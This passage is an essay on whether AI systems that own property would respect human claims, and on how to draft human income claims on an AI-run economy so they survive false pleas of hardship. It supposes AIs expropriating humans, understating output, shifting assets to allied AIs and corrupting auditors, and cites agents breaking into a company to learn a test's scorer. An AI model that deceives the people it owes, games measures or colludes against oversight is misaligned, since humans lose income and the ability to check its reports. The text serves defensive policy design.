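Pensioners are also protected because they vote and because most taxpayers expect to become pensioners themselves. People in an AI order might lack both protections. No AI expects to become human, but it might expect to become obsolete, and Assadi's argument starts from that possibility.

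### Whether other AIs would make it pay

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why the other 49 American states do not take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and would easily win a war. He argues that they hold back mainly because everyone else would then fear being next. People who fear losing their property stop working and investing, so even the winners would find less to buy. He cites the collapse of Russian production after the Bolsheviks seized industry and grain between 1918 and 1921.

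He thinks AIs that own property would reason the same way about people, and his argument does not require people to be useful. In the interview, he imagined three grades of AI. The weakest still do some useful work, but newer models will eventually make them obsolete. They will then own property and produce nothing, as people already do. If the strongest AIs set a precedent that owners who produce nothing can lose their property, the weaker ones have reason to resist, perhaps by striking or demanding higher pay. The strongest AIs might survive a strike but still lose more from it than they gained by robbing people.

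The loss v would then come from other AIs, as it must come from someone other than the creditors if the debtor does not need them. The short working life of each model also makes an AI care less about the order's reputation after its own time in charge, but more about how the order treats those who have retired.

Filan questioned whether the AIs would see it that way. They might draw the line between those who produce something and those who don't, and an AI that was still working would expect to be safe. The Alaskan and Russian examples have a related weakness, because Alaskans and Russian peasants produced things that others wanted. Filan also pointed out that AIs, unlike human conquerors, could run copies of themselves on the computers they seized. Assadi replied that computers are fragile, and that weaker AIs facing seizure could destroy their own.

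The sharpest opposition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AIs could respect one another's property and still take everything people own. By analogy, nobody who sees a farmer collect his hens' eggs concludes that he will rob his neighbours. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They are confident that people would eventually take over, though they cannot say when.

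They add that two AIs might inspect each other's minds to check for honesty, or jointly build a third AI that both trusted. People could not join such deals, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. If AIs could see one another's intentions directly, they would have less need to infer them from how each treated people.

Assadi doubts that inspection would be so easy, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves and a jointly built AI might contain a hidden back door. He also notes that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, although the man could never understand how Amazon works. Amazon and the man share a legal system, unlike people and hens, and Assadi expects people and AIs to share one too if AIs develop gradually.

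The critics have some historical support. For decades after independence, American law protected property among white citizens while allowing them to own black people. A property system can therefore last a long time while excluding people its members can easily identify, and AIs could easily identify humans. But mind-reading alone does not defeat Assadi's argument. An honest AI might openly favour a rule that the useless lose their property, and an AI that expected to become useless would still have reason to fear that rule.

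| | Number of AIs | Speed of change | Need for people | Why an AI would respect human property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assadi | Many, with differing abilities | Gradual | None | It might be next |
| Salib and Goldstein | Two sides in the model, humans and AIs | No sudden leap in AI power | Human work must stay worth buying | Trade is worth more than seizure |
| Patel | Thousands of mixed firms | Gradual at first, with very fast growth | People own what early AIs need | Leaving the system costs more than paying |
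| *If Anyone Builds It* | Possibly one, but the argument also covers many | One AI may leap ahead | None | It would not |

Everyone in the table would expect a single, self-sufficient AI to have no selfish reason to pay. Assadi thinks there is a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AIs will rapidly become much more capable by improving their own software. The critics say it is hard to tell whether one AI would dominate. Evidence about existing AIs can't settle the matter, because none of them yet supports itself with its own property.

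### What a smaller cut would tell the other AIs

Assadi's argument addresses total expropriation. Pleading hardship is much milder, because the debtor accepts that the claim is valid, cites bad times and pays 80 of the 100 it owes.

When Filan asked about partial taking, Assadi agreed that it could be economically rational. His example was Thomas Jefferson's policy towards American Indians. Jefferson thought that tribes which took up modern farming would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and he planned to get the rest through partly coerced sales. Assadi calls the plan rational, though not necessarily just. Andrew Jackson later broke treaties and drove the Cherokees from their land altogether. Assadi thinks this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes then had no reason to trust American promises. If he is right, a government could take most of a people's land through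 partly coerced sales and still find others willing to negotiate.

He thinks partial losses are more likely if people deny AIs property rights and a war follows, after which people might keep something but "less than we were supposed to get". The history of sovereign debt suggests that partial losses can happen without a war, since creditors have often accepted large haircuts in peacetime and later lent again.

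In a simple example, human claims cost an AI order 100 a year. If it cancelled them all, other AIs would fear for their own property and demand safer terms that cost the order 150 a year, more than it saved. If it instead falsely pleaded hardship to cut the claims by one-fifth, it would save 20 a year. If the other AIs would impose the same 150 for a false plea, they would deter the cut only if the chance that they judge the plea false exceeds 13 per cent (20/150). If they would impose only 30, in proportion to the cut, that chance must exceed 67 per cent (20/30). Other AIs that can easily recognise theft may therefore do little to prevent a dubious reduction, unless someone they trust can check the order's accounts.

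Some observers would also prefer to believe a plea of hardship. An AI that has lent to the order, or sells to it on credit, is more likely to be repaid if people receive less. The IMF is in a similar position when a haircut for bondholders makes its own loans safer. Assadi's argument depends on other AIs identifying with the human claimants, but in hard times those AIs may be competing with the claimants for the same money.

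A small taking could also lead to a larger one. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating someone, and that once one had done so, the rest would have less reason to hold back. If 200 AIs acted independently, the chance that at least one would expropriate someone would be about 63 per cent. Assadi found the possibility somewhat concerning, and replied that AIs might police one another to protect the system. But they would have to agree that a disputed reduction was a taking before they could police it.

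### What could count as hardship

Orvania needs relief in a drought because its people may go hungry. An AI order has no hunger, and it may not have anything similar. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If each extra hour of computing yields as many primes as the last, only its average income matters to that goal. An income of 100 in four years out of five and 50 in the fifth is worth as much to the AI as a steady 90.

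Such a debtor gains nothing from insurance, so it has no special need for relief in a bad year. Lenders also can't deter it from defaulting by threatening to withdraw the insurance, so in Grossman and Van Huyck's model it could not borrow at all.

Other AI orders might dislike risk. Losing half its computers would badly set back an order that reinvests most of its income, because it would delay everything the order hoped to build with them. How much the delay mattered would depend on goals that nobody can yet observe, so people judging its pleas of hardship would do better to look at its circumstances. It could plausibly cite a fall in output, a conflict, a shortage of energy, or better uses for the money.

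A fall in output is the closest parallel to a drought, but a rich AI order could absorb a large one. Suppose it produces 1,000 a year, needs 600 to maintain its machines and owes people 100. Its output could fall by 30 per cent before it had to choose between maintenance and paying people. A smaller fall would reduce only what it had available for its other goals. Maintenance is the closest equivalent to food for an AI order. If it neglected its power stations to pay a dividend, it would have less to pay people with later, so they might gain by accepting less now.

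An AI order fighting a rival could cite the cost of the war as a reason to pay less, as a sovereign can, and people might accept a smaller payment rather than risk victory by a rival that recognised no human claims. But the order might have started the war, and it would decide how much to spend on weapons and have good reason to keep the details secret.

A shortage of energy is the most dangerous ground for relief because it affects both sides at once. In Orvania's drought, the foreign lenders' own harvests were fine, but in an energy shortage the order would want to pay less just as people needed more to heat their homes and grow food. Salib and Goldstein's AI, which is short of energy and so has reason to seize the power supply, could describe the seizure as an emergency measure.

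The order might also say that it has better uses for the money. If it can earn 30 per cent a year by building computers, a dollar paid to people today costs it almost $14 in ten years' time. Salib and Goldstein point out that the more capable an AI is, the more it gives up by diverting resources from their best use. They offer this as a reason for it to hire people, but it also raises the cost of paying people who do no work. If hardship meant forgone returns, the order's hardship would be greatest in a boom, when its investments earned the most, but Orvania's lenders would call a default in a boom strategic.

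### Who should bear the bad years

Orvania's lenders can bear the risk of a drought better than Orvania can. With human claims on an AI order, the debtor could probably bear risk better than its creditors. The order would be vast and might care little about risk, while many people would depend on their claims for food and rent and could no longer earn a wage instead.

Suppose an AI order produces 1,000 in a normal year and 800 in a bad one, and one year in five is bad. It owes people 100 a year, and they need 70 of that to live on. If it paid only 80 in a bad year, it would keep 720 instead of 700, a gain of about 3 per cent. People's income would fall by a fifth, and what they had left after necessities would fall from 30 to 10.

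If people charged for this relief as Orvania's lenders do, they would collect 105 in every normal year, which would keep the average payment at 100. But that would not compensate them for their worse bad years. They would need about 109.5 if they value what is left after necessities the way Orvania values its spending. An order indifferent to risk would pay no more than 105, because anything higher would raise its average payment above 100. No price suits both sides, so neither would choose to include the relief in the contract. An order that paid 100 in normal years and pleaded hardship in bad ones would be taking insurance from people without paying for it, even though it could bear the risk more easily than they could.

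People with savings or other income could bear more risk. A large human fund could save in good years, though a run of bad ones might exhaust it. A fixed payment would also become a smaller share of output if the order kept growing. If output fell so far that paying people meant neglecting the power stations, people could gain from giving the order relief, even though they would be least able to afford it.

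## Drafting a human claim that survives a plea of hardship

An AI order will sometimes have a good case for paying less, for instance if it could pay in full only by letting its power stations decay. Refusing all relief may push it into repudiating the claim, but a vague promise of relief gives it an excuse it can use in any year. The drafter therefore has to define the qualifying hardship so precisely that the order cannot invoke it at will.

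Nobody has tested such a claim against an economy run by AI systems. The closest models are proposals to give people a share of the income of AI companies, which have human shareholders and are still subject to the courts.

### What existing proposals provide for a bad year

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies sign a binding contract, while enormous profits are still unlikely, to give part of any such profits away. The other parties to the contract would be "distributors", bodies that spend the money for the general good. What a company owes depends on its yearly profit before tax, as a share of gross world product (the combined output of all countries). The illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets:

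- nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of gross world product
- 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent
- 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent
- 50 per cent of profits above 10 per cent

A company that earned 2 per cent of gross world product would give away about a tenth of its profit. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything.

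Under this schedule a company has no need to plead hardship, because when its profit falls, its payment falls much faster. If the profit halved from 2 to 1 per cent of gross world product, the payment would drop by 96 per cent, from 0.209 to 0.009 per cent of gross world product. This protects the company well, but anyone living on the payments would lose almost all of that income that year.

The payments can also shrink when no company has had a bad year. In one example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company earns $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion and owes $488 billion. If the world economy were ten times larger, the company would owe about $23 billion on the same profit. A hundred companies that each earned 0.1 per cent of gross world product would together take a tenth of the world's output as profit and owe nothing. The schedule suits its purpose of sharing out an extraordinary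 windfall, but it would be an unreliable source of regular income.

More recent proposals give the public shares instead. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would make every company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half the company. Each year Congress could pay out 5 per cent of the fund's average market value, minus running costs. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this would at first give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

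The bill sets no minimum payment. Congress may spend the 5 per cent, but no citizen could sue for it, and the sum shrinks if share prices fall. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says the companies would bear such losses, not the federal government. But the public would own half of each company, and its payments would fall too. No payout can require the fund to sell shares, so Sanders expects the cash to come from dividends. He conceded to reporters that many AI companies make no profit. Even a profitable company pays no dividend if it reinvests everything it earns.

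Some AI companies have made their own offers. Mint's *Safety net cue* reports that Anthropic has committed 5 per cent of its shares to a "public benefit fund". The Blaze's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, adds that the company would contribute another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent it grows above a baseline, and that the fund's value would drop with the share price. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that six large companies each give the US government 5 per cent of their shares, worth about $800 billion in all. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, object that such a fund would run out. If the government sold a tenth of the original shares each year and prices rose by 10 per cent a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade and then have no shares left.

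OpenAI has also proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes the company as saying that the fund's returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". A broad portfolio would protect people if one AI company failed, but not if the whole economy shrank. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory". The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that they include safety nets that start automatically. These would help people in a bad year, but somebody would have to finance them when AI companies were paying less.

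| Proposal | What the public would receive | Payment in a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A share of extraordinary profits | Falls faster than profit, possibly to zero |
| Sanders's bill | Half of each large AI company's shares | Falls with share prices, and depends on dividends and on Congress |
| Anthropic's fund | 5 per cent of its shares, and more if it grows | Depends on the share price |
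| Altman's plan | 5 per cent of six companies | The government could sell shares, but at a lower price |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | A stake in a broad portfolio | Depends on the portfolio's returns |

All five leave most of the risk of a bad year with the public. That may be tolerable while most people earn wages, but not for people in an AI economy who have no other income.

### A fixed sum or a share of output

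Suppose an AI order produces 1,000 a year and owes people 100. If the contract fixes the payment at 100, the order cannot reduce it by reporting a slump. But if output grew by 30 per cent a year for ten years, it would reach 13,786, and the payment's share of output would fall from 10 per cent to an insignificant 0.7 per cent.

A claim to 10 per cent of output would grow with the economy and pay 1,379 by then. But it would make people depend on the order's accounts. If the order understated its output by 30 per cent, it would pay 70 instead of 100, and people would lose 30 a year until somebody noticed.

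A drafter can combine the two. Suppose the order owes 10 per cent of output, with a floor of 60. If an outside body confirms an emergency, the order may postpone anything it owes above 60, with interest, as long as it never has more than two years' postponed payments outstanding. While output stays at 1,000, an order that falsely claims an emergency can hold back 40 in the first year and 40 in the second. It must then pay in full until it has repaid some of the debt. The order can therefore withhold at most 80 at any time by false pleas, provided it pays the floor.

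| Claim | Output really falls to 700 | Output is 1,000 but the order reports 700 | Output is 1,000 but the order invents an emergency | After ten years of 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% of output | 70 | 70 | 100 | 1,379 |
| 10% of output, with floor and deferral | 60 now, 10 later | 70 | 60 now, 40 later | 1,379 |

False accounts do more damage than a false emergency, because the order has to make up the payments it postpones but never makes up those it avoids by hiding output. If it reported output of 700 for ten years, people would lose 300 in total. The floor helps a little by limiting the loss to 40 a year, however low the reported figure is.

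The floor has to rise as the order grows, or it will become as trivial as the fixed payment. The contract could set it each year at 60 per cent of the average payment over the previous five years. For a few years after a lasting collapse, the order would then owe a floor that still reflected the higher payments made before it.

People would also need savings. If they need 70 a year to live on, as in the previous section's example, the floor leaves them 10 short in each year of an emergency. They could cover two such years by putting aside 20 of the 30 they have to spare in a normal year.

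### Output the order might hide

The order's AI systems would probably keep its accounts, and they would know how people used the figures. Today's systems already respond to how people judge them. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* observes that they adapt their outputs to how those outputs will affect their goals. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had broken into an outside company during a test, and that their main aim was apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked. A drafter should assume that the order's systems would study any measure that determined what the order paid.

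Physical measures are harder to falsify than accounts, because power stations and data centres are large and give off heat. The U.S. Senate bill uses some physical measures to define an AI data centre. A site can qualify if it draws more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks built for at least 20 kilowatts each. An inspector could check these features without seeing the company's books.

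Electricity use is a poor substitute for output, though. If the order got 20 per cent more output from each unit of electricity every year, it would produce about six times as much after ten years with the same supply, but a claim tied to electricity would not have grown. Electricity use works better as a check on reported output. If reported output fell while electricity use did not, the contract could require the order to keep paying at the previous year's level until auditors had explained the gap. An order that really had become less efficient would overpay for a while, so the contract should let it recover the difference.

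Customers can provide another check. Under Sanders's bill, businesses that buy large amounts of AI services or equipment would have to tell the tax authorities what they had bought and from whom. A company that wanted to hide sales would need its customers to hide them too. But this check would weaken as the AI economy produced more for itself and less for outside customers.

If several independent bodies measure output, the contract can also make a false report less useful by relying on the median. Suppose five bodies estimate output, and the order persuades two of them to report 700 while the rest report 990, 1,000 and 1,010. People would lose 12 of their 100 if the contract used the average, 880, but only 1 if it used the median, 990. The order would have to corrupt a third body to move the median much. The protection disappears if all five run the same AI model on the same data, because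 a single deception could then fool them all.

A debtor that cannot falsify the figures may still try to change what they measure. Argentina's rebasing led to years of litigation even though the contract included an adjustment clause. A drafter can fix the definition of output at signing and have an outside body maintain the series, so that the debtor can't discontinue it.

Frozen definitions go out of date, however, and an AI order could change faster than any economy so far. National accounts mostly record what people buy and sell. If the order stopped selling and used its computers to search for prime numbers, most of what it produced might have no price, and it would look destitute under the old definition. The contract could value such work at the cost of the electricity and machines it used, but the order might set those prices as well.

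So the contract needs a rule for changing the definition. It could require both versions to be calculated for five years, and adjust the percentage so that the switch does not alter that year's payment. If the new definition counted 1,250 where the old one counted 1,000, people's share would fall from 10 to 8 per cent and they would still receive 100. They could still lose later if the new series grew more slowly than the old one, so the order should not choose the date of the switch.

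The U.S. Senate bill takes a looser approach. It covers AI models that took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and it directs the Treasury secretary to revise that number every year to keep it equivalent as training becomes more efficient. The threshold can keep up with the technology, but the companies it affects would lobby whoever decides what "equivalent" means.

### Income that moves elsewhere

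If the claim binds only one company, that company's income can be shifted to another. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, so that moving money within the group would not reduce what it owes. They add that a company could not lawfully avoid the claim by paying its shareholders first, because dividends can come only from what remains after its debts, including its debt under the Clause.

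They also consider a company that sells its AI to a firm that never signed. Suppose the AI is worth 300 and the Clause takes two-thirds, which leaves the shareholders 100. The sale price counts as profit, so a sale at 300 also leaves them 100, and they gain by selling only if the buyer pays more than the AI is worth.

The argument assumes that sellers want a good price. An AI order might have no shareholders, and it could sell the same assets for 30 to another AI that shared its goals. Copies of one model could cooperate closely without owning one another, so a definition of the group based on ownership would not cover them. One answer is to attach the claim to the assets, as a mortgage attaches to a house, so that anyone who acquires a data centre also acquires the obligation. Another is to charge for electricity or land regardless of who uses it. But the order could build new data centres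 where nobody enforces the charge.

Sanders's bill has an ordinary version of this problem. It would treat related companies as one when applying the $200 million threshold. If a foreign company took over an American AI company, the bill would generally treat the buyer as American if the old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. These rules cover companies that leave the country, but not a new company founded abroad to do the same work. Broader rules would have their own drawback. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) warns that the set of "AI companies" is already massive.

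The claim would have another gap if AI systems held income themselves, because courts can currently reach an AI only through the people or companies responsible for it. Windfall Trust argues for letting advanced AIs own property and make contracts, partly because they could then make legally binding commitments and governments could tax their wealth. With those rights, an AI could sign the claim and its successors could inherit the duty to pay, though this would not ensure that they paid.

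The order could also leave the claim in place and put other claims ahead of it. O'Keefe and colleagues would let companies meet their obligations in shares and issue new shares that rank above those, so that signing the Clause does not prevent a company from raising money. An AI order could issue such higher-ranking shares to friendly AIs until nothing was left for people. Sanders's bill protects the public better against dilution, since the fund would receive shares equal to half of the total whenever a company issued more. But a company still pays interest to its lenders before it pays dividends to its shareholders. A contract can cap all the claims that rank ahead of the human one, but the cap will make it harder for the order to borrow in a real emergency.

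### Shortages of the order's own making

An order that can earn 30 per cent a year by building computers has reason to invest everything and then announce that it has no cash. O'Keefe and colleagues foresee a mild form of this, in which companies make needless capital investments to keep their profits down. Under Sanders's bill, a company could openly and lawfully reinvest all its earnings and pay no dividend. The public fund would have half the votes, enough to block many decisions but not to force a dividend. The bill also instructs the fund's managers to pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, a sustainable environment and financial solvency, but it doesn't include the size of the yearly payment among these goals.

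A claim on output avoids most of this. The order owes its 10 per cent before it decides what to invest, so nobody has to judge its motives. But in a real slump the claim takes a larger share of what is left after maintenance. Suppose the order needs 600 a year to maintain its machines. In a normal year it produces 1,000, so it has 400 left and owes 100. If output falls to 700, it has 100 left and owes 70. A claim on what remained after maintenance would be gentler, but the order would then decide what counted as maintenance. The contract could instead deduct a standard allowance for each power station and data centre. The order could then increase the deduction only by building more of them.

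The contract should also deny relief for a shortage that the order caused itself. A general rule against self-inflicted hardship would invite the disagreement that divided the arbitrators in Argentina's cases. Under a narrower rule, the order could lose its right to postpone payments in any year in which it added to its stock of computers or paid money to related AIs. This rule is easier to apply, because an outsider can understand either test more easily than an argument about fault. However, an order at war might need more computers and would have to go without relief, and a cunning order could evade the rule by building them the year before.

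Investment can be a legitimate reason to pay people less now, because those who hold a share of output benefit when the order grows. If they want to give up income now for more later, they can agree to it in advance. The order shouldn't be able to make that choice for them by calling investment an emergency.

### Emergencies that never end

If the order gets relief during an emergency, it has reason to prolong the emergency. The contract can make every emergency lapse after a year unless the outside body confirms it again, and the two-year limit on postponed payments applies regardless of what that body decides. Grenada's bonds similarly allow only three deferrals.

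The interest rate matters as much as the time limit. If the order owes 5 per cent on postponed payments and earns 30 per cent on its investments, it gains about 20 a year by keeping 80 outstanding. A drafter could set the rate at 5 per cent or the growth rate of the order's output during the postponement, whichever is higher. After two years, an order that had stagnated would owe 44 for each 40 it had postponed, while one that had grown by 30 per cent a year would owe almost 68. An order that lied about hardship would then pay more for delay than an honest one, as long as the output figures were accurate.

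A real disaster may outlast any limit the drafter chooses. An order that still could not pay in full after two years of war would have to negotiate or default. The contract can let the claimants' representatives vote for more time, but they would be voting under pressure from a debtor they depended on. A five-year limit would make a forced default less likely, but it would let a dishonest order withhold 200 instead of 80.

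### Who decides and who may sue

All these terms depend on the people who apply them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that a company with windfall profits would be among the most powerful agents in the world, and might bribe, threaten or manipulate judges, witnesses and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the company pay the other side's lawyers, and giving the distributors part of the company and access to any AI that might help it in court. People might not understand an AI order's accounts without comparable AI. If the order supplied that AI, they would be relying on their opponent for advice, so the contract should let them obtain it elsewhere or have outsiders inspect it.

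Appointments need the same care. Sanders's bill would create a seven-member commission with five-year terms and at most four members from one party. The president would choose members from lists supplied by leaders of Congress and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Members could not own shares in AI companies, or work for one in the five years after leaving. These rules guard against ordinary corruption, but they leave the government with conflicting interests. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the government also buys from, taxes, investigates and sometimes subsidises these companies (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). A government that relied on AI companies for its defence might be quick to believe them when they said they could not pay.

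An AI order might also prevent a decision by leaving seats on the panel empty. The contract should therefore deny relief unless the panel confirms an emergency within, say, ninety days. This gives the order a reason to keep the panel working, but people's representatives could then gain by blocking appointments, so somebody independent of both sides must be able to fill vacancies.

Finally, somebody must be able to sue. The holders of Argentina's dollar warrants spent years disputing who had that right, and ordinary people with small claims would do worse. The legal scholar Geoffrey Manne proposed that charities give outside "contract plaintiffs" the right to monitor their managers and sue them. O'Keefe and colleagues adapt his idea to oversee a body that spends windfall money. A drafter could also use contract plaintiffs against the debtor, by naming several organisations that can each sue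 for all claimants and funding them at the start. The debtor might win over one of them and settle cheaply, so no settlement should bind the others without a court's approval, although this would also slow genuine settlements.

### How much relief to allow

Some people would prefer a claim without any relief because it is simple to judge. A payment of 100 either arrives or does not, so other AIs could recognise a breach at once, whereas a disputed emergency would give them a reason to wait. But in a real crisis the order may be unable to both pay 100 and keep its power stations running. It would then have to break the contract and, having already lost its reputation, may see no reason to start paying again.

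The cost of that danger is easy to estimate if output stays at 1,000. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a claim that always pays 100 a year is worth 2,000. If q is the yearly chance that the order repudiates it for good, it is worth:

100 / (0.05 + q)

With a 1 per cent chance each year, the value falls to about 1,667, and with a 5 per cent chance it falls to 1,000.

Suppose the floor and the right to postpone payments remove this danger, but the order abuses them as far as it can and never returns the 80. The claim is still worth at least 1,920. People are better off granting the relief if the yearly chance of repudiation without it is more than about 0.2 per cent, or once in 480 years. Relief would not remove the danger entirely, so the true threshold is higher, but postponement clearly costs little for the protection it gives.

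Tolerating bad measurement costs far more. If the order understates its output by 30 per cent every year, the claim pays 70 and is worth 1,400. People should accept that only if a rigid claim would have more than a 2.1 per cent chance of being repudiated each year. A drafter can therefore be generous about when the order pays, but should set strict rules for measuring what it owes.

A claim can also provoke repudiation if its payments grow too large in a boom. Ukraine's warrants had no cap after 2025, and the government eventually replaced them. A claim to 10 per cent of output would cost the order 1,379 a year after a decade of rapid growth, while the harm it would suffer by defaulting might not have grown. The percentage could fall as output rises, for example to 5 per cent of anything above 5,000, which would reduce the payment to 939. The Windfall Clause's rate instead rises, to as much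 as 50 per cent. A rising rate is fairer if wealth is concentrating in one company, but it gives that company the strongest reason to escape the claim when it is most powerful.

### What the clauses cannot do

If the order stops paying the floor, the limit of 80 no longer holds. People then lose 100 a year, and they cannot recover it through better wording.

A contract can be written to discourage default by requiring collateral, assets that the order leaves with a third party and forfeits if it breaks the terms. Collateral worth 200 would be enough to discourage the order from keeping the 80 it had postponed. But if it repudiated the whole claim, the order would save this year's 100 and later payments worth 2,000, so deterring repudiation would take collateral worth at least 2,100, more than two years of the order's entire output. The third party would also have to be strong enough to keep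 the assets if the order tried to take them back.

Agreeing on a claim and starting payments early can help. O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to make small payments well before they earn a windfall, because a company that has already paid will find it harder to argue that it never meant to be bound, and the institutions that receive the money will have had practice handling it. They also warn that companies will become less willing to sign as large profits become more likely. People would likewise get better terms from an AI order if they negotiated while it still needed their land, power stations and consent.

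O'Keefe and colleagues accept that their contract depends on the rule of law, which it cannot guarantee. The same is true of any human claim on an AI order. If no court, trading partner or rival AI can penalize a breach, the order can ignore the claim however well it is drafted.
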